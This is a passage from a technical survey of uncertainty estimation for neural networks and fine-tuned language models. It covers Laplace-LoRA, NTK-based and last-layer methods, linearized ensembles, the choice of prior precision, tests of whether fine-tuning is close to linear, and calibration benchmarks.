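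$$\sum_n (a_na_n^\top)\otimes(g_ng_n^\top)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_n a_na_n^\top\Bigr)\otimes\Bigl(\sum_n g_ng_n^\top\Bigr)$$

The approximation is good if the size and direction of the inputs are only weakly related to the gradients. For the matrix A above, the factors are 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8, while the full covariance would be 32,768 × 32,768. The factors in the 64-matrix example take up 8.6 gigabytes in total. Keeping only the ten most important directions of each large factor reduces this to roughly 20 megabytes.

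The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
2. Run the training data through the model again and accumulate the two factors for every adapter matrix.
3. Choose the prior precision.
4. For a new input, compute the Jacobian with respect to the adapter weights, and use it with the factors to get the variance of each output.

Step 4 makes queries more expensive than with a last-layer method, since each output needs its own backward pass through the model.

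These error bars cover every adapted layer, but they reflect only the uncertainty about the adapter weights that remains after fine-tuning. The frozen base weights contribute no variance, even if the model learned something wrong in pretraining. The curvature estimate also ignores correlations between adapter matrices, including between A and B in the same adapter. A and B are multiplied together, much like difficulty and discrimination, which is a reason to use linearized predictions here instead of running the model with sampled adapters.

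*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. It treats the second linear layer of every expert as uncertain and adds no adapters. Both Kronecker factors are large in this case. For a layer with 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs, they would together have 138 million entries, three times as many as the layer has weights, so the method computes low-rank versions directly without building the full factors.

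Only the tokens that the model sent to an expert contribute to that expert's curvature. An expert that handled few training tokens therefore keeps a wide posterior, which seems useful for detecting rare kinds of input. But the method treats the weights that choose the experts as known, so its error bars don't include uncertainty about whether the model chose the right expert.

### Adding information from earlier layers

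Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, try to recover the missing part of the kernel at nearly the price of a last-layer method. They look for a matrix M that predicts the earlier-layer derivatives from the final features, so that E(x)ᵀ ≈ M h(x), and fit it by least squares on training inputs. The variance, written for a prior precision of 1 and a noise variance of s², becomes

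$$v(x) = h(x)^\top\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_n h_nh_n^\top + (I+M^\top M)^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}h(x)$$

The ordinary last-layer formula has I where this method has (I + MᵀM)⁻¹. The method is therefore a last-layer method with a looser prior, which is loosest for the features that predict large derivatives in the earlier layers. Loosening a prior cannot reduce the variance, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the method's error bars are never narrower than those of the ordinary last-layer method.

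M would be huge, with a row for every earlier weight, but the formula needs only MᵀM, which has one row for each final feature. To save more computation, they estimate both MᵀM and the sum over training examples from a random subset. They prove that the resulting error in the variance shrinks with the square root of the subset's size and doesn't grow with the size of the full dataset. The subset must contain at least as many examples as features, so a model with 4,096 features needs earlier-layer gradients for at least 4,096 examples.

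This method can miss differences in uncertainty between inputs, because it gives any two inputs with the same final features the same error bar. In the two-weight network, for example, the earlier-layer derivative is −x and the only final feature is 1. The best constant prediction of −x over the training inputs 1 and −1 is zero, so M = 0 and the variance is still 1/21 everywhere.

The method improved on the plain last layer on standard benchmarks. In regression on concrete-strength data, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 3.39 to 3.10, and for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029. Using only 40% of the regression data to compute the error bars made almost no difference.

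The largest gain came in a task where an agent repeatedly chooses between actions by sampling rewards from its posterior. The best action gives a high reward only in a small region of the input space, and an agent whose error bars are too narrow may never discover this. In the hardest version, regret was 55.8% of a random agent's with the plain last layer and 21.8% with the richer one.

However, a variational last-layer method had a regret of 24.4% on the same task, in results that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took from an earlier paper. That method also treats only the final layer as uncertain, but it fits the posterior by optimization instead of using the curvature. Its AUROC for telling white wines from red ones was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the richer last layer and 0.88 for the plain one. Much of the plain last layer's deficit on these tasks may therefore come from how it fits the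 posterior, and less from leaving out the earlier layers.

### Ensembles of linearized networks

It's also possible to treat all the weights as uncertain without computing a covariance matrix. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, train an ensemble of linear models around a single trained network:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ to the trained weights.
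2. Starting from there, run gradient descent on the training loss of the linearized network until it fits the data again.
3. Repeat this about ten times and use the variance of the predictions as the error bar.

Gradient descent on a linear model can move the weights only along combinations of the training Jacobians. It removes the noise that affects the training outputs and leaves the rest untouched, so the finished models agree on the training data and may disagree elsewhere. For squared-error loss, Wilson and colleagues prove that the results are samples from a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and no observation noise:

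$$v(x) = \gamma^2\,\bigl[K(x,x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)\bigr]$$

where K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. The proof requires the network to have enough weights to fit any set of training outputs in its linearized form. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

For a model with a billion weights, ten ensemble members take up 40 gigabytes. Each member's prediction requires a Jacobian-vector product (the derivative of the output along one direction in weight space), which takes roughly as much computation as running the network once or twice more.

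The absence of observation noise matters when there are many training examples for each uncertain weight. In the two-weight network, the two examples together determine both weights, so the ensemble members are identical and the variance is zero everywhere. With only the example at x = 1, the ensemble's variance at x = 3 is 2.00 for γ = 1, compared with 2.38 for the Laplace approximation. The difference of 0.38 comes from the weight direction that the data constrain only up to noise. A reward model trained on noisy human judgments also has this kind of uncertainty.

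Wilson and colleagues tested the method on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. Their networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 100 units to four hidden layers with up to 1,000. They compared the method with deep ensembles of ten networks, a linearized Laplace approximation and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during further training. The table gives NLL and computing time for five of the datasets.

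| Dataset | NLL, linearized ensemble | NLL, deep ensemble | NLL, linearized Laplace | Time, linearized ensemble | Time, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −2.40 | −1.65 | −2.48 | 0.15 s | 102 s |
| Naval | −2.55 | −1.76 | 25.3 | 0.30 s | 97 s |
| Power plant | −0.89 | −1.01 | 29.4 | 0.17 s | 80 s |
| Protein | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.4 s | 1,015 s |
| Song | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 92 s | 2,563 s |

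The linearized ensemble was far faster than the deep ensemble, and its ECE was at least as good on eight of the nine datasets. The deep ensemble had a better NLL on six of the nine, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. Each member of the deep ensemble also learned how noisy the data were at each input, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

They also tested image classifiers, up to ResNet50 (about 25 million weights). For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, ECE was 0.005 for the linearized ensemble and 0.013 for the deep ensemble, which took 18 times as long. The plain network had an ECE of 0.006 and a slightly better NLL than the linearized ensemble (0.298 against 0.302). The linearized ensemble was better at detecting images of other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.840 for the plain network. On CIFAR-10, its variance was much higher for wrong answers than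 for right ones, but the test images also served as the validation set in that experiment, so the result may be too favourable.

### Is it worth including the earlier layers?

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compare the last-layer kernel with the full NTK, using theory and experiments, in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* and conclude that for most purposes the last layer is not sufficient.

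Their theoretical measure is the Bayes free energy. This is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over everything the prior allows. A lower free energy means that the prior was a better match for the data. For a Gaussian process it is

$$F = \tfrac12\,e^\top C^{-1}e + \tfrac12\log\det C + \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Here e is the vector of differences between the training labels and the mean prediction, and C is the kernel matrix of the n training examples with the noise variance added to its diagonal. The first term measures misfit, and the second penalizes a prior that allows too many different outcomes.

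They analyse networks with random weights and random labels, in the limit where layer width and dataset size grow in proportion. When the layers are very wide compared with the number of examples, the NTK and the last-layer kernel can reach the same minimum free energy. When examples far outnumber the units in a layer, only the NTK can still approach that minimum. The second case is common. For example, ResNet50 has 2,048 final features, and the standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, or 625 per feature.

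Wilson and colleagues argue that this disadvantage comes from using random weights, because in their experiments with small networks the last-layer kernel had the lower free energy after training. But a lower free energy is weak evidence of good error bars. Once a network fits its training data, e is close to zero and the comparison depends only on the determinant. The NTK is the last-layer kernel plus a non-negative contribution, so with the same prior precision and noise variance, the NTK's determinant is never smaller. The last-layer kernel then has the lower free energy whether or not its error bars are good away from the data.

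We can check this in the two-weight network, where both training errors are zero. The determinant of C is 0.21 for the last-layer kernel and 4.41 for the NTK. Free energy therefore favours the last layer by ½ log 21, or about 1.5, even though the last-layer error bar is the same at x = 10 as at x = 0.

The direct comparisons are more convincing. On the nine UCI datasets, the last-layer version had a better average NLL on seven, often by a small margin. On image classifiers, including ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, neither version was consistently better at separating correct answers from wrong ones or from unfamiliar images. In another test, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was trained to classify film reviews, and the variance of its predictions was used to find its mistakes. The AUROC was 0.842 with all the weights and 0.823 with the last layer, a difference within the variation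 between five runs. Using all the weights took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, while using the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes.

For inputs that resemble these benchmarks, the last layer looks like a sensible default. The two-weight network shows that this choice can fail badly when the final features don't change with the input, and average benchmark scores may not reveal such cases. The largest language model in the comparison also has only 124 million weights, which is small compared with current reward models.

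### Setting the prior precision

All these methods require someone to choose the prior precision δ or, for a linearized ensemble, γ, where γ² plays the role of 1/δ.

One way to choose δ uses only the training data and maximizes the marginal likelihood. Under the Laplace approximation,

$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\delta) \approx \log p(\text{data}\mid\theta^*) - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\sum_i\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

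where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix. A δ that is too large makes the trained weights look improbable, and one that is too small spreads the prior over many functions that the data rule out. In the two-weight network with both examples, both eigenvalues are 20 and the squared length of θ* is 1. If we keep the weights fixed, the best value is δ = 1.83, which gives a variance of 0.458 at x = 3 instead of 0.476. Dialameh and colleagues choose the prior precision for their expert layers by marginal likelihood too.

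Directions that the training data don't constrain have an eigenvalue of zero, so they add nothing to the sum. The marginal likelihood sets δ from the size of the trained weights and from the constrained directions. The method then applies the same δ to the unconstrained directions, which can dominate the error bar on an unusual input.

The main alternative is to try several values of δ and keep the one with the lowest NLL or ECE on held-out validation data. For linearized ensembles this takes little computation, because the variance is proportional to γ² and the ensemble doesn't need retraining. Wilson and colleagues search for the γ that minimizes ECE on validation data in their regression experiments.

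But validation inputs usually resemble the training inputs, and there the error bars hardly depend on δ. Take the two-weight network with only the training example at x = 1:

| Prior precision | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 20.4 |

A developer could not distinguish between these two settings using validation data near x = 1, because the variance there differs by only about 5%. At x = 3 it differs by a factor of almost nine, close to the tenfold error that reversed the ranking of two responses in the earlier example of cautious reward scores. The developer therefore needs labelled examples of unusual inputs to set the scale for them.

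Tuning can fail even on ordinary test data, as it did on the power plant and naval datasets. For the linearized Laplace approximation, Wilson and colleagues tried ten values of the prior variance between 0.01 and 100 and kept the one with the best validation ECE. They searched the same range for the noise level. On the power plant data, the tuned approximation predicted as accurately as the linearized ensemble, but its NLL was 29.4, compared with the ensemble's −0.89, and its ECE was 0.163, compared with nearly zero for the ensemble.

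For classifiers, they suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the largest γ that keeps the ensemble's training loss below that of the original network. Their settings ranged from 0.01 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 to 1 for a small network on MNIST. For a given network, a hundredfold change in γ would change the variance given by the formula above by a factor of 10,000. A poor choice of γ doesn't harm query selection, because γ doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. Changing δ in a Laplace approximation, however, can alter the ranking, because it affects the unconstrained directions much more than the constrained ones.

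The table compares the four constructions, with r standing for the number of final features.

| Method | Cost for a large model | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | An r × r matrix; one ordinary run of the network for each query | Uncertainty about how to weigh the final features | Differences between inputs that don't show up in the final features |
| LoRA adapters with Kronecker-factored curvature | Two factors for each adapter matrix; one backward pass per output for each query | What the fine-tuning data leave open in every adapted layer | Uncertainty in the frozen weights; correlations between adapter matrices |
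| Last layer with subsampled NTK features | Gradients of all layers for at least r training examples; queries as for the last layer | The part of the earlier-layer gradients that the final features predict | The rest of the earlier-layer gradients |
| Ensemble of linearized networks | About ten extra sets of weights; about ten Jacobian-vector products for each query | Directions in all the weights that the training data leave free | Uncertainty that remains because the labels are noisy |

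## Checking whether the linear approximation holds in large networks

Linearized error bars are exact for the linear model, but developers want error bars for the network. Their accuracy for the network depends on how closely the linear model matches it, and over what range of weights.

### Two claims about linearity

Research on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) often assumes that the network behaves almost like its first-order expansion at the initial weights θ₀ throughout training, up to the final weights θ*. This is called lazy training. The Jacobian hardly changes, so training only reweights features that the network already had. In feature learning, by contrast, the Jacobian changes during training, and so do the similarities between inputs.

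The Laplace approximation at θ* requires the network to be close to linear in its weights across the width of the posterior around θ*, even if it was not close to linear along the path the weights took during training.

A network can be far from linear over the course of training and still be nearly linear across the posterior around its trained weights. The one-weight network f(x) = θ²x shows this. If training starts at θ = 1 with a single example, whose target is 4 at x = 1, it moves θ to 2 and doubles the derivative with respect to θ from 2 to 4. The linear expansion at θ = 1 reaches the target only at θ = 2.5, where the real network outputs 6.25. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the posterior for θ has a standard deviation of about 0.05. One standard deviation above θ = 2, the network outputs 4.2025 and the expansion at θ = 2 gives 4.2. If the posterior had a standard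 deviation of 1, then two standard deviations below θ = 2 the network would output 0 and the expansion would give −4.

| Method | What has to be linear |
|---|---|
| NTK at the initial or pretrained weights, used to predict the trained network | The whole path from θ₀ to θ* |
| Laplace approximation at θ*, on adapters or on all the weights | The network across the posterior around θ* |
| Ensemble of linearized networks at θ* | The network across the spread of the ensemble's weights |
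| Last-layer Laplace approximation | Nothing more, if the output is a weighted sum of the final features |
| Forecast of how much a new label will narrow an error bar after retraining | The path from θ* to the retrained weights |

The last row matters for query selection, because the forecast holds the Jacobian fixed and retraining may change it.

### How linear is fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is a favourable case for lazy training because it starts from a network that may already do much of the task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the expansion at the pretrained weights predicted the effect of fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed about the same. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and 16 or 64 training examples per label. Eight of 14 text-classification tasks consistently met both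 conditions. The thresholds, which they set by hand, were lenient because the linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Regression with the NTK came much closer to fine-tuning when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. The gap was then at most about 3 percentage points on tasks where it was as much as 16 points without a prompt. On TREC, a question-classification task, the prompt was only a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel reached 56% accuracy against 80% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues argue that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the weights need to change only slightly. Reward models usually have a new output layer that produces a score, so they may be closer to the case without a prompt.

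Similar accuracy between the kernel and fine-tuning isn't enough to establish that the network followed a linear path. On AG News, a news-classification task, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer, but the fine-tuned network failed the linearity test. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) extended the comparison to 1,000 training examples and found a correlation of 0.97 between the test performance of the two methods as the data grew, but this doesn't establish linearity either.

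Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound the gap and measure it. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. For squared-error loss and gradient descent with very small steps, they prove that after training time t the outputs on the training data satisfy

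$$\lVert f - f_{\text{lin}}\rVert \le 2L^2E\left(\frac{4L'E}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

E is the size of the pretrained network's error on the training data. L limits how fast the outputs change with the weights, and L′ limits how fast the Jacobian changes with them. The bound grows with the square of the training time if there is no penalty, but a penalty eventually slows this to growth in proportion to time.

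The bound keeps growing as training continues, though, so it becomes uninformative for long training runs. It also stays above zero for an exactly linear network (L′ = 0), because the proof compares a penalized network with an unpenalized linear model. A strong penalty limits how closely the network can fit the data, while the linear model keeps fitting it. The paper also doesn't compute the bound for a real network. Its numerical check of smoothness measures how outputs change with the input, whereas L and L′ concern the weights.

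The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical (CoLA) and film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). They compared the fine-tuned network's predictions with those of its linearized counterpart using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

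| Penalty λ | KL divergence, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | KL divergence, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 80.2% | 0.560 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.320 | 89.3% |

The accuracies are those of the fine-tuned network. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy, and a penalty of 10 does so on CoLA. The strongest penalty halves the divergence but lowers accuracy by five points.

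For a task with two classes, however, these are large gaps. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.210 when one model gives a probability of 50% and the other 79%. Even 0.106 corresponds to 50% and 72%. On SST-2, the divergence of 0.540 is what results if the network gives 90% to "positive" and the linear model gives it only 40%, which reverses the answer, or if the network is 96.5% confident and the linear model always gives 50%. The averages might come from a minority of reviews on which the models disagree severely, but even then the gaps are too large to ignore. By comparison, a variance of 1 on a logit of 2 lowers the probability only from 0.88 to 0.84.

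How far the weights move from their starting point is a poor predictor of the gap between the network and its linear approximation. On SST-2, lowering the penalty from λ = 0.5 to 0 increased that distance from 0.70 to 2.52, but the divergence fell slightly.

All these results concern the path from the pretrained weights. They are evidence against using the pretrained NTK to predict a fine-tuned RoBERTa's probabilities, but they don't show whether the network is linear around its fine-tuned weights.

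### Larger language models

Errors were much smaller in tests on larger models. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the expansion around the starting point at the fine-tuned adapter weights. For models with up to 34 billion weights, the error was below 1% of the output with LoRA and similar adapters, and below 3% when the base model was stored in 4-bit precision. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of 0.0065 to 0.018 for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

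These figures don't contradict the RoBERTa results, because Li and colleagues divide the error by the size of the output rather than by how much fine-tuning changed it. If fine-tuning raises a logit from 10 to 10.2 and the expansion predicts 10.1, the error is about 1% of the output but half of the change. Error bars concern changes in the output, so the error relative to the change is the relevant figure. Li and colleagues also insert the real fine-tuned weights into the expansion, whereas in the theory of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues the linear model follows its own training path.

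Li and colleagues attribute the small errors to how little the adapters move, which is on average less than 0.2% of the size of the full model's weights. Small movement is weak evidence of linearity by itself. Zheng and Proutiere (2026) assume linearity in *Curvature-Guided LoRA* to design better starting values for adapters, but they also warn that small weight changes in large language models can produce large differences in the loss.

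*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) uses a better measure, comparing predicted changes with actual ones. The experiment updated Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100 items from a test of factual knowledge. The first-order prediction closely matched the change in the target's logit for step sizes up to 0.01, with a slope near one, but was inaccurate at 0.1. A large language model can therefore be close to linear at one step size and far from linear at a step size ten times larger.

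Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested whether the NTK stays fixed during fine-tuning. They computed the NTK matrix for pairs of inputs before and during training and measured the cosine similarity between the two versions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the similarity was mostly above 0.99 over ten epochs of LoRA training. In full fine-tuning of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, it never fell below 0.985.

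This supports lazy training for their purpose, ranking training examples by usefulness. It is less reassuring for error bars, because cosine similarity ignores the kernel's overall size, which Wang and colleagues note does change. If every kernel entry doubled, the similarity would still be exactly 1, but the prior variances would double.

The measure can also miss a change in the part of the kernel that matters most for the error bar. Suppose 100 inputs from one task each have a similarity of 1 to the others and 2 to themselves. If fine-tuning raises each input's similarity to itself from 2 to 3, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is still 0.996. But with a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at another input of the same kind doubles from 1.01 to 2.02. The training data remove almost all the uncertainty that the inputs share, so the error bar comes mostly from the part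 specific to each input, which contributes little to the cosine.

### Linearity across the posterior

None of these tests of language models used weight changes drawn from a posterior. The evidence on such changes comes from smaller image classifiers. If a network were linear in its weights across its posterior, sampled weights would give the same predictions in the original network as in the linearized one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Immer and colleagues, the original network was much less accurate with sampled weights than the linearized one, so it was far from linear over the full width of its posterior.

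A second-order expansion shows why many small departures from linearity can add up:

$$\text{average of } f(x,\theta)-f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\nabla^2_\theta f(x,\theta^*)\,\Sigma\bigr)$$

The trace sums the curvature of the output over all directions in weight space, weighting each direction by its posterior variance. Even if the output curves only slightly in each of a million directions, the total can be large unless positive and negative curvatures cancel.

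Posterior draws can also lie much further from the trained weights than fine-tuning moves the weights. Rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in all 12 layers of RoBERTa-base have about 295,000 weights, and a few thousand two-class examples can constrain only a few thousand directions. With a prior precision of 1, a typical draw therefore lies about 540 from the trained weights, while unpenalized fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.96 on CoLA and 2.52 on SST-2. Keeping the draws within about 1 would take a prior precision near 300,000. Evidence that the network stays close to linear during fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that it does so across the posterior with a prior precision of 1, where the distances are hundreds of times larger.

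### The objection from singular learning theory

The Laplace approximation assumes that the posterior is roughly Gaussian. In a regular statistical model, this assumption becomes accurate as data accumulate, because only one setting of the weights fits best and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. Neural networks are not regular, because many weight settings produce the same function, which makes some eigenvalues of the curvature matrix zero. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes such models. Their posteriors concentrate around the set of equally good weights, which can bend and cross itself, and need not become Gaussian even with unlimited data.

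Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* a main result of the theory, that after n training examples a Bayesian model's expected excess error is about κ/n, where κ is the learning coefficient. κ is half the number of weights in a regular model but can be much smaller in a singular one, so counting weights can overstate a singular model's effective complexity. They add that the coefficient is still poorly understood for large networks. Adding the prior precision to the diagonal makes the curvature matrix invertible, but the width of the Gaussian in the degenerate directions then comes entirely from the prior, so the objection still applies.

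Defenders of linearized methods can reply that error bars concern outputs, not weights. If a direction u has zero curvature, its contribution to the output variance is

$$\frac{\bigl(J(x)\,u\bigr)^2}{\delta}$$

which is zero when moving along u leaves the output at x unchanged. The posterior over the weights may have the wrong shape in that direction without affecting the error bar.

The reply works for exact symmetries. In a LoRA adapter, for example, doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, and so the output for every input. But few of the degenerate directions come from exact symmetries. Changes of this kind span 64 directions in a rank-8 adapter with 65,536 weights, or 4,096 directions in the earlier example of a model with 64 adapters and 4.2 million weights. A training set of 10,000 human comparisons constrains at most 10,000 more. Almost all the remaining directions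 leave the training comparisons unchanged to first order, but they may change the output for a new input.

Rosso and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the Jacobian of a new input is orthogonal to the Jacobians of all the training examples and the input's variance keeps its pre-training value, ‖J(x)‖²/δ. For a reward model trained on English essays, the reply may therefore hold for another essay but fail for a Welsh poem, because the poem's error bar would depend mostly on an assumed Gaussian prior.

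The linear approximation can also make the error bar too narrow, because it ignores parameter changes that affect the output only at second order. Take the network f(x) = abx, with 100 observations at x = 1 that are all zero, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. Training ends at a = b = 0, where the Jacobian is zero for every input, so the linearized variance is zero everywhere. But the output changes when a and b both move away from zero. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives the output a standard deviation of 0.08 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = 10.

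### How the variance should shrink with more data

The rate at which an estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data is another way to test it. For a linearized Laplace approximation we can work out what to expect. Each training example adds a term of similar size to the curvature, so after N examples of the same kind the variance is roughly

$$v(x)\approx\frac{A(x)}{N}+\frac{B(x)}{\delta}$$

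The first term comes from directions that the data constrain. B(x) is the squared length of the part of J(x) that no combination of the training Jacobians can reproduce, and it is zero when the input is familiar enough.

Rosso and colleagues confirmed the 1/N rate on Two Moons, an artificial task in which points belong to one of two interlocking crescents. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, small enough to compute the full Gauss-Newton matrix. They used 5 to 500 training examples and prior precisions from 0.001 to 1. The matrix's largest and average eigenvalues grew in proportion to N, and the variance curves for every prior precision approached the 1/N rate.

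This network has only about 250 weights, fewer than the largest number of examples, and the test points came from the same crescents as the training points, so the experiment covers the case where B(x) matters least. For an input with a large B(x), ten times as much data of the same kind would barely narrow the error bar.

Other methods gave less predictable results. Rosso and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of image classifiers with deep ensembles, posterior sampling and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and estimates uncertainty from the variation in the outputs. The estimates followed power laws in N, but the exponents depended on the method, the architecture and even the learning-rate schedule. When the researchers combined dropout with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, the estimated epistemic uncertainty rose as the training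 set grew.

A less encouraging result, and the one most relevant to large models, comes from Rosso and colleagues, who applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a pretrained language model. The uncertainty stayed flat as they fine-tuned the model on increasing amounts of data from two question datasets. They suggest that the fine-tuning data were too few to matter next to the huge amount of pretraining data. Given the formula above, most of the variance may instead have come from directions that the fine-tuning data never constrained. Either way, an estimate that doesn't fall as labels accumulate doesn't show a developer which labels would help. Developers should therefore plot the estimate against the number of training examples before using it to select queries.

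### A test that developers can run

A developer can test linearity across the posterior directly, without retraining the model:

1. Fix the prior precision and compute the posterior in the usual way.
2. Collect about 100 familiar inputs that were not in the training data and 100 shifted ones, such as texts in another language or responses from a newer model.
3. Draw about 30 weight changes Δ from the posterior, and scale each by c = 0.1, 0.3 and 1.
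4. For each input, run the original network with the weights θ* + cΔ and record the change in its output. Compute the linear prediction of that change, cJ(x)Δ, with a Jacobian-vector product.
5. Compare the two, separately for familiar and shifted inputs, using the relative gap

$$G(c)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }\bigl[f(x,\theta^*+c\Delta)-f(x,\theta^*)-c\,J(x)\Delta\bigr]^2}{\text{mean of }\bigl[c\,J(x)\Delta\bigr]^2}}$$

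This takes 18,000 runs of the network and 6,000 Jacobian-vector products, since each product can be reused at all three scales. G divides the error by the predicted change, so a large output cannot make a large error look small. For the one-weight network f(x) = θ²x at θ = 2, G(1) is 0.02 when the posterior standard deviation is 0.05 and 0.43 when it is 1.

In a smooth network, G should grow roughly in proportion to c while the departures from linearity are small. If G is largest at c = 0.1, rounding error is a likely cause, and the developer should repeat the test in 32-bit precision. A developer who needs a lower bound on a reward should also compare the lowest few percent of the outputs. The linear model can be badly wrong about a tail even when its standard deviation is nearly right, as it was at x = 3 in the two-weight ReLU network.

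A large gap on familiar inputs usually means that the perturbed networks no longer fit the training data. The linearized predictions may still be useful, as they were for Immer and colleagues, but the developer can't interpret the error bars as the range of outputs the network itself would give. A gap that is small on familiar inputs and large on shifted ones is easier to overlook, because the usual validation data won't show it.

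Raising the prior precision until the test passes proves nothing, because any smooth network is close to linear over a narrow enough posterior. Last-layer methods pass automatically when the output is a weighted sum of the final features. With these methods, a developer can fine-tune the model a few more times on different subsets of the data and check whether the features of the shifted inputs change between runs. If they do, the last-layer error bars omit a source of uncertainty that the linearity test cannot detect.

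## Measuring calibration in fine-tuned language models

A network can be close to linear across its posterior and still give poor probabilities, for instance because the prior precision is wrong, so researchers also score the probabilities directly. For language models, they mostly use multiple-choice questions, because the model can answer with one letter and its probabilities for the letters are easy to check.

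### The standard test

1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter on a few hundred to a few thousand questions from one question set.
2. Apply the uncertainty method, which replaces the model's probabilities for the answer options with new ones.
3. Measure accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) on other questions from the same set.
4. Measure them again on different question sets. After training on OpenBookQA (elementary science), the science questions in ARC count as a small shift. University subjects from MMLU, which covers many fields, count as a large one.

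Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, trace this procedure to the Laplace-LoRA paper, which appeared in its final form in 2024, and note that essentially all later work has adopted it. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, list these scores for the same model and six question sets, where "plain" is the fine-tuned model without any correction:

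| Question set | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, plain | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
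| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA looks excellent compared with plain fine-tuning. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence, so giving each word a probability of 50% yields an NLL of 0.69. The plain model had a much higher NLL on the small set, although it was right 68% of the time, because it was very confident in its wrong answers.

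Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieves most of the improvement that Laplace-LoRA does. On the small Winogrande set, it achieves 99% of the reduction in NLL. Laplace-LoRA has lower NLL on all six sets and lower ECE on five, but its NLL advantage is never more than 0.05.

### Comparisons in papers that propose a rival

Two papers from 2026 each propose a new method and compare it with Laplace-LoRA. Researchers have more reason to tune the method they are proposing than the ones they hope to beat, so these results may understate what Laplace-LoRA can do.

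Lin and colleagues generate the adapter weights from small random matrices and learn the distribution of those matrices during fine-tuning, which avoids calculating curvature. On Llama-2-7B, their method had lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA on four of the six question sets, but Laplace-LoRA had lower ECE on four.

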